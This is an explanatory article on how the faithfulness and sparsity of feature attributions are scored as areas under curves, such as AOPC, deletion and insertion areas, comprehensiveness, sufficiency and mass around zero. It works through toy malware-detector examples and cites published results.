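# Area-under-curve scores for the faithfulness and sparsity of feature attributions, and the thresholds behind them

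## What are faithfulness and sparsity, and why are they summed up in one number?

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to a particular output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the features. Researchers use attributions to find out why a neural network flagged a file or labelled an image as it did. Dozens of methods compute attributions, and they often disagree, so researchers also need ways to grade the results. Two common criteria are faithfulness, which is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model's output depends on, and sparsity, which is how far it concentrates relevance in a few features. Evaluators often summarize each as the area under a curve.

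### A small example

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) studied an Android malware detector whose input is a list of yes-or-no features of an app, such as the permissions the app requests and the functions its code calls. For malicious apps, the permissions SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE consistently received high scores, as did getSimCountryIso, a function that reads the country of the SIM card. This fits what Android malware does. The FakeInstaller family, for example, makes money by secretly texting premium-rate numbers.

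A much simpler, hypothetical detector just adds up points. Every app starts at 0.10. SEND_SMS adds 0.50, READ_PHONE_STATE adds 0.25 and getSimCountryIso adds 0.15. The INTERNET permission has no effect, and the feature "touchscreen" subtracts 0.05 because harmless apps tend to have it. An app with all five features scores 0.95, and the obvious attribution for that output is the list 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0, −0.05. A positive value in the list marks evidence for the verdict, and a negative value marks evidence against it.

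In a real network the features interact across several layers and nobody can read the contributions off like this. Methods have to estimate them, and five come up repeatedly:

- Gradients: the score of a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly.
- Integrated Gradients (IG): the method averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, often all zeros, to the actual input, and multiplies it by the difference between the two.
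- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP): the method starts from the output and passes its value backwards through the network, keeping the total the same at every layer.
- LIME: the method runs the model on many copies of the input with random features blanked out, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the scores.
- SHAP: in its general-purpose form it works like LIME, but with weights that turn the coefficients into Shapley values, game theory's measure of each player's fair share of a joint payoff.

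The first three need access to the inside of the model. LIME and SHAP only need to run it.

The choice of attribution method affects which features appear important. Warnecke and colleagues applied six methods to a system that detects vulnerabilities in source code, and each method produced a different set of ten highest-scoring features. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

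### Either property without the other

An attribution is faithful if it picks out what the model relied on. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photo of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful attribution has to highlight the road, even though a person asked to mark the car would leave it out. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language models, distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones, which agree with human judgment.

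Sparsity matters because a person has to read the explanation. People can take in a whole heatmap at a glance, but Warnecke and colleagues also studied a malware detector that reads raw bytecode, where a single app can have up to 520,000 features. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ask for sparsity even in heatmaps, saying that a good one highlights the relevant parts of the image "and not more". Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, trace the idea to the mental effort an explanation demands, though they concede that the formulas in use mostly measure some form of its size.

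The toy detector shows that an attribution can be faithful or sparse without being both. Suppose one method returns the scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for the five features in the order above. The scores rank the features correctly, but they are all high, so they don't show that two of the five contributed nothing to the verdict. Suppose another method gives INTERNET a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0. That attribution is about as sparse as possible, but it is unfaithful.

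Real methods can also give sparse explanations that are not faithful. On the bytecode detector, plain gradients gave explanations almost as sparse as those from LRP, but Warnecke and colleagues found that only IG and LRP picked out features whose removal made a real difference to the classifier. They conclude that an effective method must be both faithful and sparse. But if a model spreads its decision over thousands of features, a faithful attribution will be long, because a short one would leave some of them out.

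### Removing features

There is no true list of contributions to compare against for a real network, so evaluators test faithfulness indirectly. They remove the features with the highest attribution scores and run the model again. If the attribution was right, the output should fall. In the toy case, removing SEND_SMS lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.45, while removing INTERNET leaves it unchanged.

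"Removing" needs some care, because most models accept only inputs of a fixed form. Evaluators therefore overwrite the feature with a replacement value. For yes-or-no features zero is natural, since it describes an app that does not request the permission. For bytecode, Warnecke and colleagues substituted an instruction that does nothing. Images are harder, because a black square is itself something to see. Samek and colleagues filled each removed patch with random pixel values. Petsiuk and colleagues discuss grey and blur and find fault with both: a classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings, while an oval piece of a photo on a plain background may look to it like a balloon. Subhash and colleagues stress that this choice has a significant effect on the result. (It is separate from the reference input inside a method like IG, although the two are often the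 same value.)

Evaluators must also choose a cut-off that separates the relevant features in the list from the irrelevant ones. A top-k cut-off selects a fixed number or share of the highest-scoring features, such as the top 10 or the top 5%. With a score-interval cut-off, every feature whose score falls within a band around zero counts as irrelevant, however many there are.

Removal tests normally use the top-k form and depend only on the order of the scores, so the overconfident list 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 does as well on them as the true contributions. Measures of sparsity can use the interval form, which depends on the sizes of the scores but not on which feature has which score. Dividing the true contributions by the largest of them gives 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0 and −0.1. A band from −0.2 to 0.2 then marks two of the five features as irrelevant, but none in the overconfident list. For a malicious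 app studied by Warnecke and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.2 on the same kind of scale left an analyst 14 features to inspect with LRP and 2,048 with LEMNA, a method designed for security applications.

Features can be removed in two orders. Most-relevant-first, which Samek and colleagues used, starts with the highest attribution score, and the output falls early if the attribution is faithful. Least-relevant-first starts with the lowest, and a faithful attribution keeps the output high for as long as possible. In the toy case, the second order first removes the touchscreen, which raises the output to 1.00, and then INTERNET, which leaves it unchanged.

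The two orders reveal different mistakes. Removing the top features reveals false positives, which are highly ranked features that do not matter. Removing all the other features reveals false negatives, because the output drops sharply if an important feature was ranked too low. DeYoung and colleagues call the drop in the first test comprehensiveness (higher is better) and the drop in the second sufficiency (lower is better).

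### Why not just pick a cut-off?

The simplest evaluation fixes one k and reports the drop, but there is rarely a good reason to choose a particular k. When Warnecke and colleagues compared lists of top features, they used the top 10 because an expert might plausibly look at ten features, then used 50 for the bytecode detector because its inputs are so long. DeYoung and colleagues had a more principled rule, setting k for each dataset to the average number of words that human annotators had marked as evidence. But the model may rely on more or fewer words than the annotators marked. DeYoung and colleagues also note that turning continuous scores into a yes-or-no selection "forces us to pick a particular threshold k". Subhash and colleagues call the choice "somewhat arbitrary", because in most cases the scores have no obvious gap at which to cut.

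This would be harmless if every k gave the same verdict. It doesn't, even with five features. Suppose method A ranks the features SEND_SMS, INTERNET, READ_PHONE_STATE, getSimCountryIso, touchscreen, and method B ranks them READ_PHONE_STATE, SEND_SMS, getSimCountryIso, INTERNET, touchscreen. The toy detector's output after removal of the top k features is then:

| k | True order | Method A | Method B |
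|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

An evaluator prefers A when testing at k = 1 but B when testing at k = 2. At k = 3, B looks perfect even though its first two features are in the wrong order, because a single cut-off tests only which features made the list, not their order.

The usual remedy is to vary the cut-off over a range of values, plot the output at each one, and report the area under the curve, which amounts to an average over the cut-offs. Samek and colleagues did this for images in 2015, removing one small region after another. DeYoung and colleagues adapted the idea to text and averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. For sparsity, the band around zero widens step by step, and the curve records the share of scores inside it. With an average, the result doesn't depend on a single k, the order of the features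 counts, and each method gets one number that fits in a table. But the average includes cut-offs that people may never use. For example, an analyst who reads ten features has little interest in what happens when half the input is removed.

### A different AUC

Several of these papers call their areas AUC, for "area under the curve", which is easy to misread because in most of machine learning AUC means the area under a classifier's ROC curve. That curve also comes from sweeping a threshold, but it plots the share of positives that the classifier correctly flags against the share of negatives that it flags by mistake. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, whatever the dataset.

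The area under a removal curve can't be read like a ROC score. A removal curve plots the model's output against the number of features removed, without using correct labels, and a smaller area under it is better. On the Android detector with yes-or-no features, Warnecke and colleagues report an area of 0.446 for IG, which was the best result of the six methods but would be worse than chance as a ROC score. Removing features in random order also has no fixed score, because the area differs for every model and dataset, so DeYoung and colleagues publish the scores of random orderings next to the others.

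They also report a score much closer to a classifier's AUC. It treats the words that human annotators marked as the correct answers and measures how well the attribution scores recover them, using the area under a precision-recall curve, a relative of the ROC curve. This area measures plausibility, or agreement with people, and can rank methods differently from faithfulness. On movie reviews, the model's attention weights (the weights it gives to each word when combining them) scored 0.417 on plausibility, while LIME scored 0.280. On comprehensiveness averaged over the five cut-offs, LIME scored higher, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

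### The choices inside a sweep

A sweep still needs a lowest and a highest cut-off, a grid of points between them, and a weight for each point. Published papers differ on all of these. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 regions, which is 15.7% of the image, because they cared mainly about the most relevant parts. DeYoung and colleagues went up to half the text, but four of their five cut-offs fall within the top-ranked fifth, and all five count equally.

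The toy example shows that such choices can matter. Averaged over k = 1, 2 and 3, the output is 0.37 for method A and 0.32 for method B, so B wins. If the sweep stops at k = 2, they tie. If it measures only k = 1 and k = 3, A wins by 0.325 to 0.375. If it uses all three points but counts the first twice, A wins again, by 0.39 to 0.41. The detector and the two rankings are the same in every case. The sweep has replaced the choice of one cut-off with the choice of a range, a grid and a weighting, so readers of any published area can reasonably ask whether the better method would still win under another, equally defensible set of choices.

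## How is a faithfulness curve turned into an area?

Almost all published faithfulness areas come from two curves, though they differ in which features are removed first, what is recorded after each removal and how the results are averaged. Let y(k) be the model's output after the top k features are removed, and z(k) its output when only the top k features remain and all the others are set to replacement values. "Output" means the score of the class that the model predicted for the intact input, even if the altered input would get another label. The original output is y(0).

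### A worked example

Suppose a model's output of 1.0 is the sum of five contributions: 0.40, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05. Removing a feature takes away its contribution and changes nothing else. Methods A and B rank the five features differently:

| k | A removes | A: total drop | B removes | B: total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
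| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The output y(k) is 1 minus the total drop, so A's curve runs 1.00, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.25, 0 and B's runs 1.00, 0.75, 0.50, 0.10, 0.05, 0. The total drop, averaged over the five steps, is 0.62 for A and 0.72 for B.

B scores better than A, even though A ranks the most important feature first and B ranks it only third. A scores worse because its second and third features are nearly irrelevant, so the output hardly changes between the first step and the third. B's top three features are the three that matter, in slightly the wrong order.

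### AOPC

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", the name that Samek and colleagues gave to their average for images. They overwrote blocks of 9 × 9 pixels, most relevant first. For L removal steps, the score of one image is

AOPC = [(y(0) − y(0)) + (y(0) − y(1)) + … + (y(0) − y(L))] / (L + 1)

and the published figure is the mean over all images. The first term is always zero, but it counts in the denominator. Each of the other terms is the vertical distance between the original output and the curve, which is why the name speaks of an area *over* the curve. Higher is better.

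The calculation is simple but needs many runs of the model. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images per dataset and 100 removal steps, and repeated the process ten times to even out the effect of the random pixels. Two such configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation. This long running time helps explain why many evaluators stop early or measure only a few points.

A drop is negative when removing a feature raises the output, as removing the touchscreen feature did in the toy malware detector. AOPC subtracts such a rise from the total. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a related score, PGI (prediction gap on important features), which disturbs the top features with random noise and records the absolute change in the output. Under PGI, a feature that held the output down therefore counts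 as much as one that pushed it up.

### Descriptive accuracy, deletion and insertion

Other evaluators plot the output itself instead of the drop. Warnecke and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as the score of the originally predicted class after the k most relevant features have been set to zero:

DA(k) = y(k)

A low descriptive accuracy indicates a good explanation, despite the name. Warnecke and colleagues average the curves of all test samples and report the area under the resulting curve. On the bytecode detector, the area was 0.499 for Integrated Gradients and 0.504 for LRP, but 0.966 for SHAP and 0.983 for LEMNA. Since the areas are on a scale from 0 to 1, they can be read as average outputs. With LEMNA's ranking, the detector's score for its original prediction averaged about 98% as the instructions ranked most important were removed.

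Petsiuk and colleagues use the same curve for their deletion area, but always continue it until the whole image is black. They set the next batch of pixels to zero, record the class probability, and repeat. The horizontal axis is the fraction of pixels removed, so the area again lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

Their insertion area uses the other curve, z(k). It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most relevant first. A good ranking brings the class probability back quickly, so higher is better. For the image classifier ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues report these averages:

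| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE, the paper's own method, averages the model's output over thousands of random masks. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer, and the sliding window covers one square of the image at a time. The four methods rank in the same order on both areas, here and on a second network, VGG16.

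For a single input, the deletion area and AOPC contain the same information if they use the same steps and averaging. The deletion area is the average output, which equals the original output minus the average drop, or AOPC. The original output does not depend on the attribution, so the two scores rank all methods alike, except that lower is better for the deletion area and higher is better for AOPC.

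Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, interpret a deletion area of 0.27 for a photo of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely stops recognizing the bird. This reading is exact only if the output stays at 1 and then falls to 0 in one step. In the worked example, method B has a deletion area of 0.38, but the output is already down to 0.10 after three of the five features are removed and reaches zero only after the fifth.

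### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung and colleagues use both curves and record the drop on each:

comprehensiveness at k = y(0) − y(k)

sufficiency at k = y(0) − z(k)

The name "sufficiency", like "descriptive accuracy", is misleading about the direction, since a low value is the good one.

DeYoung's five cut-offs are percentages because texts vary greatly in length. This also removes a problem that *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out: if k is different for each dataset, the scores are not comparable across datasets. DeYoung and colleagues borrow the name AOPC for the averages, along with Samek's denominator:

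average comprehensiveness = [0 + C(1%) + C(5%) + C(10%) + C(20%) + C(50%)] / 6

Here C is the comprehensiveness at each cut-off, and the zero is its value before any text is removed. As written, the formula gives five-sixths of the plain mean of the five comprehensiveness values. The sufficiency average has the same form, but its extra term compares the full text with an empty one and is not zero. That term is the same for every ranking, so it shifts all the scores equally.

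Sufficiency can be negative. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the words that LIME ranked highest had an average sufficiency of −0.079, so the model was on average more confident with those words alone than with the whole text.

Other papers use the same names for somewhat different calculations. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) remove the words one at a time until none are left and average the results over the number of words, N. They call this average comprehensiveness when the most relevant words are removed first, and sufficiency when the least relevant are removed first. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages both scores over 5, 10, 20 and 50%, without the 1% step. A comprehensiveness of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cut-offs were used.

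### A curve for a whole dataset

All the scores so far begin with a curve for each input. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, draw one curve for the whole test set. In every text, they replace the words with the highest attribution scores with a mask token, a placeholder, starting at 0% of the words and rising in steps of 10% to 100%. At each step they measure the model's F1 score on the masked texts, which combines precision (the share of texts assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of texts in a class that the model finds). The area under this threshold-performance curve is called AUC-TP.

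The paper's formula subtracts the masked performance from the original performance, which would make higher scores better. But according to the results table, lower is better, which is consistent with an area under the masked performance itself. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the best method for a Transformer model scored 37.05, compared with 56.05 for a random ranking. On the 100-point scale, 37.05 corresponds to an average F1 of about 0.37, compared with the model's F1 of 0.89 on intact texts.

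The best method multiplies the gradient by the input. This gives a long list of numbers for each word, which the evaluator has to condense into one score. The figure of 37.05 comes from taking the list's L2 norm (its length as a vector). When Atanasova and colleagues took the mean instead, the same method scored 56.98, slightly worse than random.

Unlike the other scores, AUC-TP is based on F1, so it changes only when masking changes a predicted label. If masking lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.60, AOPC records a large drop, but F1 stays the same because the label is still correct. F1 also compares predictions with the true labels, so masking can raise it by correcting a prediction that was originally wrong. The class score more directly measures what drives a model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

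Side by side, the main scores look like this:

| Score | Altered input | Quantity plotted | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Top k regions removed | Drop in output | Higher |
| Descriptive accuracy | Top k features removed | Output | Lower |
| Deletion area | Top k pixels removed | Output | Lower |
| Insertion area | Top k pixels restored | Output | Higher |
| Average comprehensiveness | Top k% of words removed | Drop in output | Higher |
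| Average sufficiency | Only top k% of words kept | Drop in output | Lower |
| AUC-TP | Top k% of words masked | F1 on the dataset | Lower |

### The same curve can give several numbers

Even with an agreed curve, the arithmetic varies. Some authors count the starting point and others leave it out. Some take a plain average of the points, while others join the points with straight lines and measure the area underneath, which is the trapezoidal rule. In practice this rule gives the first and last points half the weight of the others. Applied to the two curves of the worked example, these conventions give:

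| Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop over steps 1–5 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Average drop over steps 0–5 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Average output over steps 0–5 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Area under the output, trapezoidal rule | 0.48 | 0.38 |

B is better in every row because the choice of convention doesn't change the order of the methods when the sweep is complete. Dividing by L + 1 instead of L shrinks all scores by the same factor. Hama and colleagues show that the trapezoidal rule differs from the plain sum by an amount that depends only on the two ends of the curve. In a complete sweep, these ends are the same for all methods, because every ranking starts from the intact input and ends with all features replaced. If the sweep stops early, the last point depends on the ranking, and the choice of rule can matter. Across papers, however, conventions may differ, so scores of 0.60 and 0.62 may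 describe quite different curves.

Hama and colleagues prefer a different score for regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as a house price and neither end of the curve has to be near zero. They draw a straight line from the first point of the curve to the last and measure the area between the line and the curve. When contributions simply add up, a random order follows this line on average. In the worked example, the area under the line is 0.50, and the area is 0.02 smaller under A's curve and 0.12 smaller under B's. On this scale A is barely better than chance, which its average drop of 0.62 doesn't show.

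With many inputs, an evaluator can compute an area for each input and average the areas, or average the curves and compute one area. The result is the same if all inputs share the same grid, because averaging and computing an area are both sums and their order doesn't matter. The results can differ if the grid counts features and the inputs have different lengths. Suppose one text has 10 words and another has 100, and in both the output falls from 1 to 0 as soon as the top word is removed. With percentages on the horizontal axis, the trapezoidal areas are 0.05 and 0.005, and their mean is 0.0275. With word counts on the axis, and the short text's output held at 0 after all its words are removed, the averaged curve has an area of 0.005. For AUC-TP, the evaluator has no such choice, because the F1 score of a dataset is not an average of scores for single texts.

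### How much each position counts

An average over cut-offs looks neutral, but it gives every position in the ranking a particular weight. In the worked example, the feature that goes first is missing at all five steps, so its contribution appears in all five drops. The feature that goes second appears in four, and the last one in only one. More generally, if the contributions add up and the sweep removes all N features one by one, the feature in position j is missing from step j to step N, which makes N − j + 1 steps. Dividing by N gives

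average drop = sum over all positions j of c(j) × (N − j + 1) / N

where c(j) is the contribution of the feature that goes j-th. For five features the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Method A's score is therefore 0.40 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.62, and method B's is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.24 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.72. The score is highest when the contributions go in order of size, which here gives 0.78. The formula also reproduces published figures. Edin and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a linear model with contributions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the correct order, and with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 the sum is indeed 0.75.

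Because the weights fall linearly with rank, swapping two neighbouring features changes the score by the difference between their contributions divided by N, whether they are in positions 1 and 2 or positions 4 and 5. In a long ranking, the top positions also get only slightly more weight than those well below them. With 1,000 features, the tenth has a weight of 0.991 and the hundredth 0.901. An analyst who reads only the first ten features would never see the hundredth, but a method that demotes an important feature from tenth place to hundredth still gets about 91% of the credit for it.

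The weights depend on the grid of cut-offs. Shanklin and colleagues show how to treat any of these curve scores as an expected value over a randomly drawn cut-off, where each cut-off has a fixed probability. A feature in position j is removed whenever the drawn cut-off is j or larger, so in an additive model its weight is the probability of drawing such a cut-off. In the plain average over DeYoung's five percentages, a word in the top 1% has a weight of 1 because it is removed at all five cut-offs. The weight falls to 0.8 for words from there to 5%, 0.6 up to 10%, 0.4 up to 20%, 0.2 up to 50%, and 0 for the bottom half.

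Real models are rarely additive, so a feature's effect usually depends on which features have already been removed. Hama and colleagues show that the joint effect of a group of features enters the sum only from the step at which the last member of the group is removed. In their three-feature example, expressed as drops in the output, removing one feature alone lowers the output by 3, 2 or 1. The first two features overlap, so removing both lowers it by, say, 3.5 instead of 5. Removing all three lowers it by 4.5. The Shapley values, which share the overlap equally, are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so SHAP would ideally rank the features 1, 2, 3. The cumulative drops for that order are 3, 3.5 and 4.5, which sum to 11. For the order 1, 3, 2, they are 3, 4 and 4.5, which sum to 11.5.

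The ranking from the exact Shapley values thus scores worse than a different ranking. Hama and colleagues don't regard either measure as mistaken. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order in which features could be removed, while the area depends on a single order. The two agree for additive models and for models such as logistic regression, which pass a weighted sum of the features through a curve that always rises.

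### Insertion is removal in reverse

Insertion looks like a separate experiment, since it builds an input up instead of taking it apart. But suppose that it uses the same replacement values as removal. After k steps of insertion, the top k features have their original values and the other N − k have replacement values. An evaluator who removes the *least* relevant features first gets exactly the same input after N − k steps. Insertion therefore produces the same inputs as least-relevant-first removal, in the opposite order:

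output after removing the m least relevant features = z(N − m)

For method A, insertion gives the outputs 0, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. Removing the least relevant features first gives 1.00, 0.75, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0. The second curve is the first in reverse, so both have an area of 0.52 by the trapezoidal rule, and reporting both would repeat the same measurement. A full sweep of sufficiency also uses these inputs, and measures how far each output lies below the original output.

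The identity fails if the replacement values differ, as in the RISE experiments, where deletion sets pixels to black and insertion starts from a blurred image. The two areas can then differ because of the replacement values as well as the order of removal.

Deletion and insertion test the model on different inputs, except at the two ends of their curves. How much information the second test adds depends on the model. If the features' contributions to the output are additive, it adds none, because deleting the top k features lowers the output by exactly as much as inserting them raises it. In the worked example, the deletion areas are 0.48 and 0.38 and the corresponding insertion areas are 0.52 and 0.62, so each pair sums to 1.

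Redundant features break this symmetry. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the input contains either of two suspicious words, P or Q, and 0 otherwise, ignoring a third word, R. For the ranking P, Q, R, the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0, 0. For P, R, Q it is 1, 1, 1, 0, which is worse because the useless word R is removed before Q. Insertion gives 0, 1, 1, 1 for both rankings because P alone restores the output, so only deletion distinguishes them.

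Trained language models show such differences too. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights scored better than a random ranking on average comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081, where higher is better) but worse on average sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). Whether attention appears better than chance therefore depends on which of the two scores is used.

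*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) nevertheless argues for deletion, on the grounds that it tests the model near the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary black one. However, with the same black replacement and a complete sweep, both tests use images with the same numbers of pixels replaced, from none to all, so neither stays closer to the original overall. The argument is stronger for the part of the curve where good rankings stand out. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early, when most of the image is still intact, whereas it makes the insertion curve rise early, when the input is a few patches on a black background.

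## How is sparsity turned into an area?

A sparsity area is calculated by widening the band around zero instead of removing features, so it needs only the list of scores and no further runs of the model.

### Mass around zero

Warnecke and colleagues call their version the mass around zero, or MAZ. They scale the scores of an explanation to the range from −1 to 1 and draw a histogram h of the scaled scores, normalized so that its total is 1. A window then opens at zero and grows equally in both directions. For each half-width r, MAZ is the share of scores inside the window:

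MAZ(r) = ∫ h(x) dx, taken from −r to r, for r between 0 and 1

In the toy malware detector, the contributions divided by the largest one were 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0 and −0.1. The curve starts at 0.2 because the window at r = 0 contains only the INTERNET permission, whose contribution is 0. It rises to 0.4 at r = 0.1, where the touchscreen's −0.1 enters the window, then to 0.6 at r = 0.3, 0.8 at r = 0.5 and 1 at r = 1. The area under these steps is 0.62. For the overconfident list 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, the curve stays at zero until r = 0.6, and the area is 0.20.

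A higher area means a sparser explanation. The curve of a sparse explanation rises steeply near zero and then flattens, because most features have scores close to zero. A late rise means that many features score almost as high as the top one. Warnecke and colleagues saw a strong rise close to r = 1 for LEMNA on the source-code detector. They attribute it to LEMNA's design, which includes a constraint (the fused lasso) that favours similar scores for neighbouring tokens.

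### The mean divided by the maximum

The area has a simple closed form. Take one feature and let a be its absolute score divided by the largest absolute score in the list. The feature lies outside the window while r is smaller than a, and inside it from r = a to r = 1. It therefore counts over a stretch of length 1 − a. The curve is the average over all features, so the area under it is the average of these lengths:

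area = 1 − (mean absolute score) / (largest absolute score)

An evaluator can get the exact area without the histogram or the sweep by subtracting the mean of the scaled absolute scores from 1. For the toy detector, these scores add up to 1.9 and their mean is 0.38, so the area is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, the same value found above.

The formula gives an area of 0 if all features have the same absolute score. The maximum is 1 − 1/n for n features, reached when only one feature has a nonzero score. This maximum is 0.80 for five features, 0.90 for ten, and practically 1 for the largest apps on the bytecode detector, with 520,000 features.

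### Two lists of ten scores

Suppose one method gives a feature a score of 1 and the other nine a score of 0.1 each (vector 1). Another method gives two features a score of 1 and the other eight a score of 0 (vector 2). Most readers would probably call vector 2 sparser, since it leaves two features to look at and rules out the rest. The area favours vector 1, though only just:

| Calculation | Vector 1 | Vector 2 |
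|---|---|---|
| MAZ at r = 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 |
| MAZ at r = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Exact area from r = 0 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average height up to just below r = 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Trapezoidal sum in steps of 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Below r = 0.1, the curve of vector 1 is at zero and the curve of vector 2 is at 0.80, so vector 2 gains 0.08 in area. From r = 0.1 to r = 1, the curve of vector 1 is higher by 0.10, so vector 1 gains 0.09. The two areas become equal at r = 0.9, so vector 2 has the larger area in any sweep that stops earlier.

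Sweeping the cut-off from 0 to 1 gives the range from 0.9 to 1 the same weight as the range from 0 to 0.1. Few people would use a cut-off as high as 0.9, because it treats a feature with 89% of the top score as irrelevant. An analyst who wants to know how many features can safely be ignored will care much more about low cut-offs.

The trapezoidal sum widens the gap from 0.01 to 0.05. For vector 1, it uses a straight line from 0 at r = 0 to 0.90 at r = 0.1, although the true curve stays at zero until r reaches 0.1. This adds 0.045 to the area. The coarse grid also makes the sum sensitive to small changes in the scores. If the nine small scores were 0.101 instead of 0.1, the exact area would still round to 0.81, but the count at r = 0.1 would include none of them. The trapezoidal sum would drop from 0.86 to 0.77, below vector 2's 0.81. The closed form avoids both problems when the aim is the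 area of the full sweep.

### What moves the ratio

The largest score sets the scale for all the others, so a single extreme value can make an attribution look sparse. Ten equal scores have an area of 0. Multiplying one of them by ten turns the scaled list into vector 1, which has an area of 0.81. The other nine scores haven't changed, so an analyst has no better reason to ignore those features. A method that produces an occasional spike, perhaps from noise, will therefore tend to score well.

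Adding irrelevant features also raises the area. Vector 2 has an area of 0.80, but adding 90 zeros raises it to 0.98, although there are still two features to read. Padding can have this effect. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) examined classifiers that recognize domain names generated by malware, and padded every name with zeros to the maximum length of 253 characters. Names from one malware family, Qadars, have 16 characters including the ending. If the padding positions got scores of zero and an evaluator counted them, the area for such a name would be at least 0.94, even if all 16 real characters had equal scores.

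Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, treat this property as desirable and explicitly require that extra zeros make an explanation sparser. They explain the same time-series model in different forms of its input, such as time steps or frequencies, which can differ in length. In their view, picking out two features achieves more when there are twice as many to choose from. That is reasonable if sparsity means selectivity. If it means how much a person has to read, the total number of features doesn't matter, and the number of scores above a stated cut-off is more informative than any share.

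Even without padding, some data make every method look sparse. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which most pixels are black. Their mushroom data are similar, with 22 categorical features converted to 120 yes-or-no features that are mostly empty. Because high sparsity on such data is weak evidence about the explanation, they report the change in sparsity relative to an ordinarily trained model on the same data and do not interpret the absolute level.

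The area depends only on the mean and maximum of the scores. Suppose vector 3 consists of 1, 0.9 and eight zeros. Its scores add up to 1.9 and have a maximum of 1, like those of vector 1, so both vectors have the same area, 0.81. Yet vector 3 has only two nonzero scores, while almost half of vector 1's total is spread over nine features. The full MAZ curves show this difference. At r = 0.05, the curve is at 0.80 for vector 3 and at 0 for vector 1.

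### Variants and their scaling

Since the window is symmetric, the sign of a score never affects MAZ. Drichel and Meyer take absolute scores, normalize them to the range from 0 to 1, and use a one-sided histogram. Their printed formula integrates this histogram from 0 to 1, which would give 1 for every explanation. They presumably meant the upper limit to be r, which gives the same curve as that of Warnecke and colleagues as long as the scores are divided by the largest one.

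The area can be computed without a histogram. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, compute the fraction of features whose score is at or below each of eleven thresholds, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. If the scores are absolute values divided by their maximum, these fractions are points on the MAZ curve, and joining them with straight lines gives the trapezoidal areas of 0.86 and 0.81 above.

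How the scores are scaled matters more than how they are counted. Dividing by the largest absolute score keeps zero at zero. Min-max scaling, also common, subtracts the smallest score and divides by the distance between the smallest and the largest, which moves zero if some scores are negative. For example, the list 1, −1 and eight zeros has the same absolute scores as vector 2, and so an area of 0.80. Min-max scaling turns the 1 into 1, the −1 into 0 and the eight zeros into 0.5. The area falls to 0.50, and the feature with the strongest evidence against the verdict gets the lowest score, as if it were the least relevant. With a single score of −1 and nine zeros, the area drops from 0.90 to 0.10.

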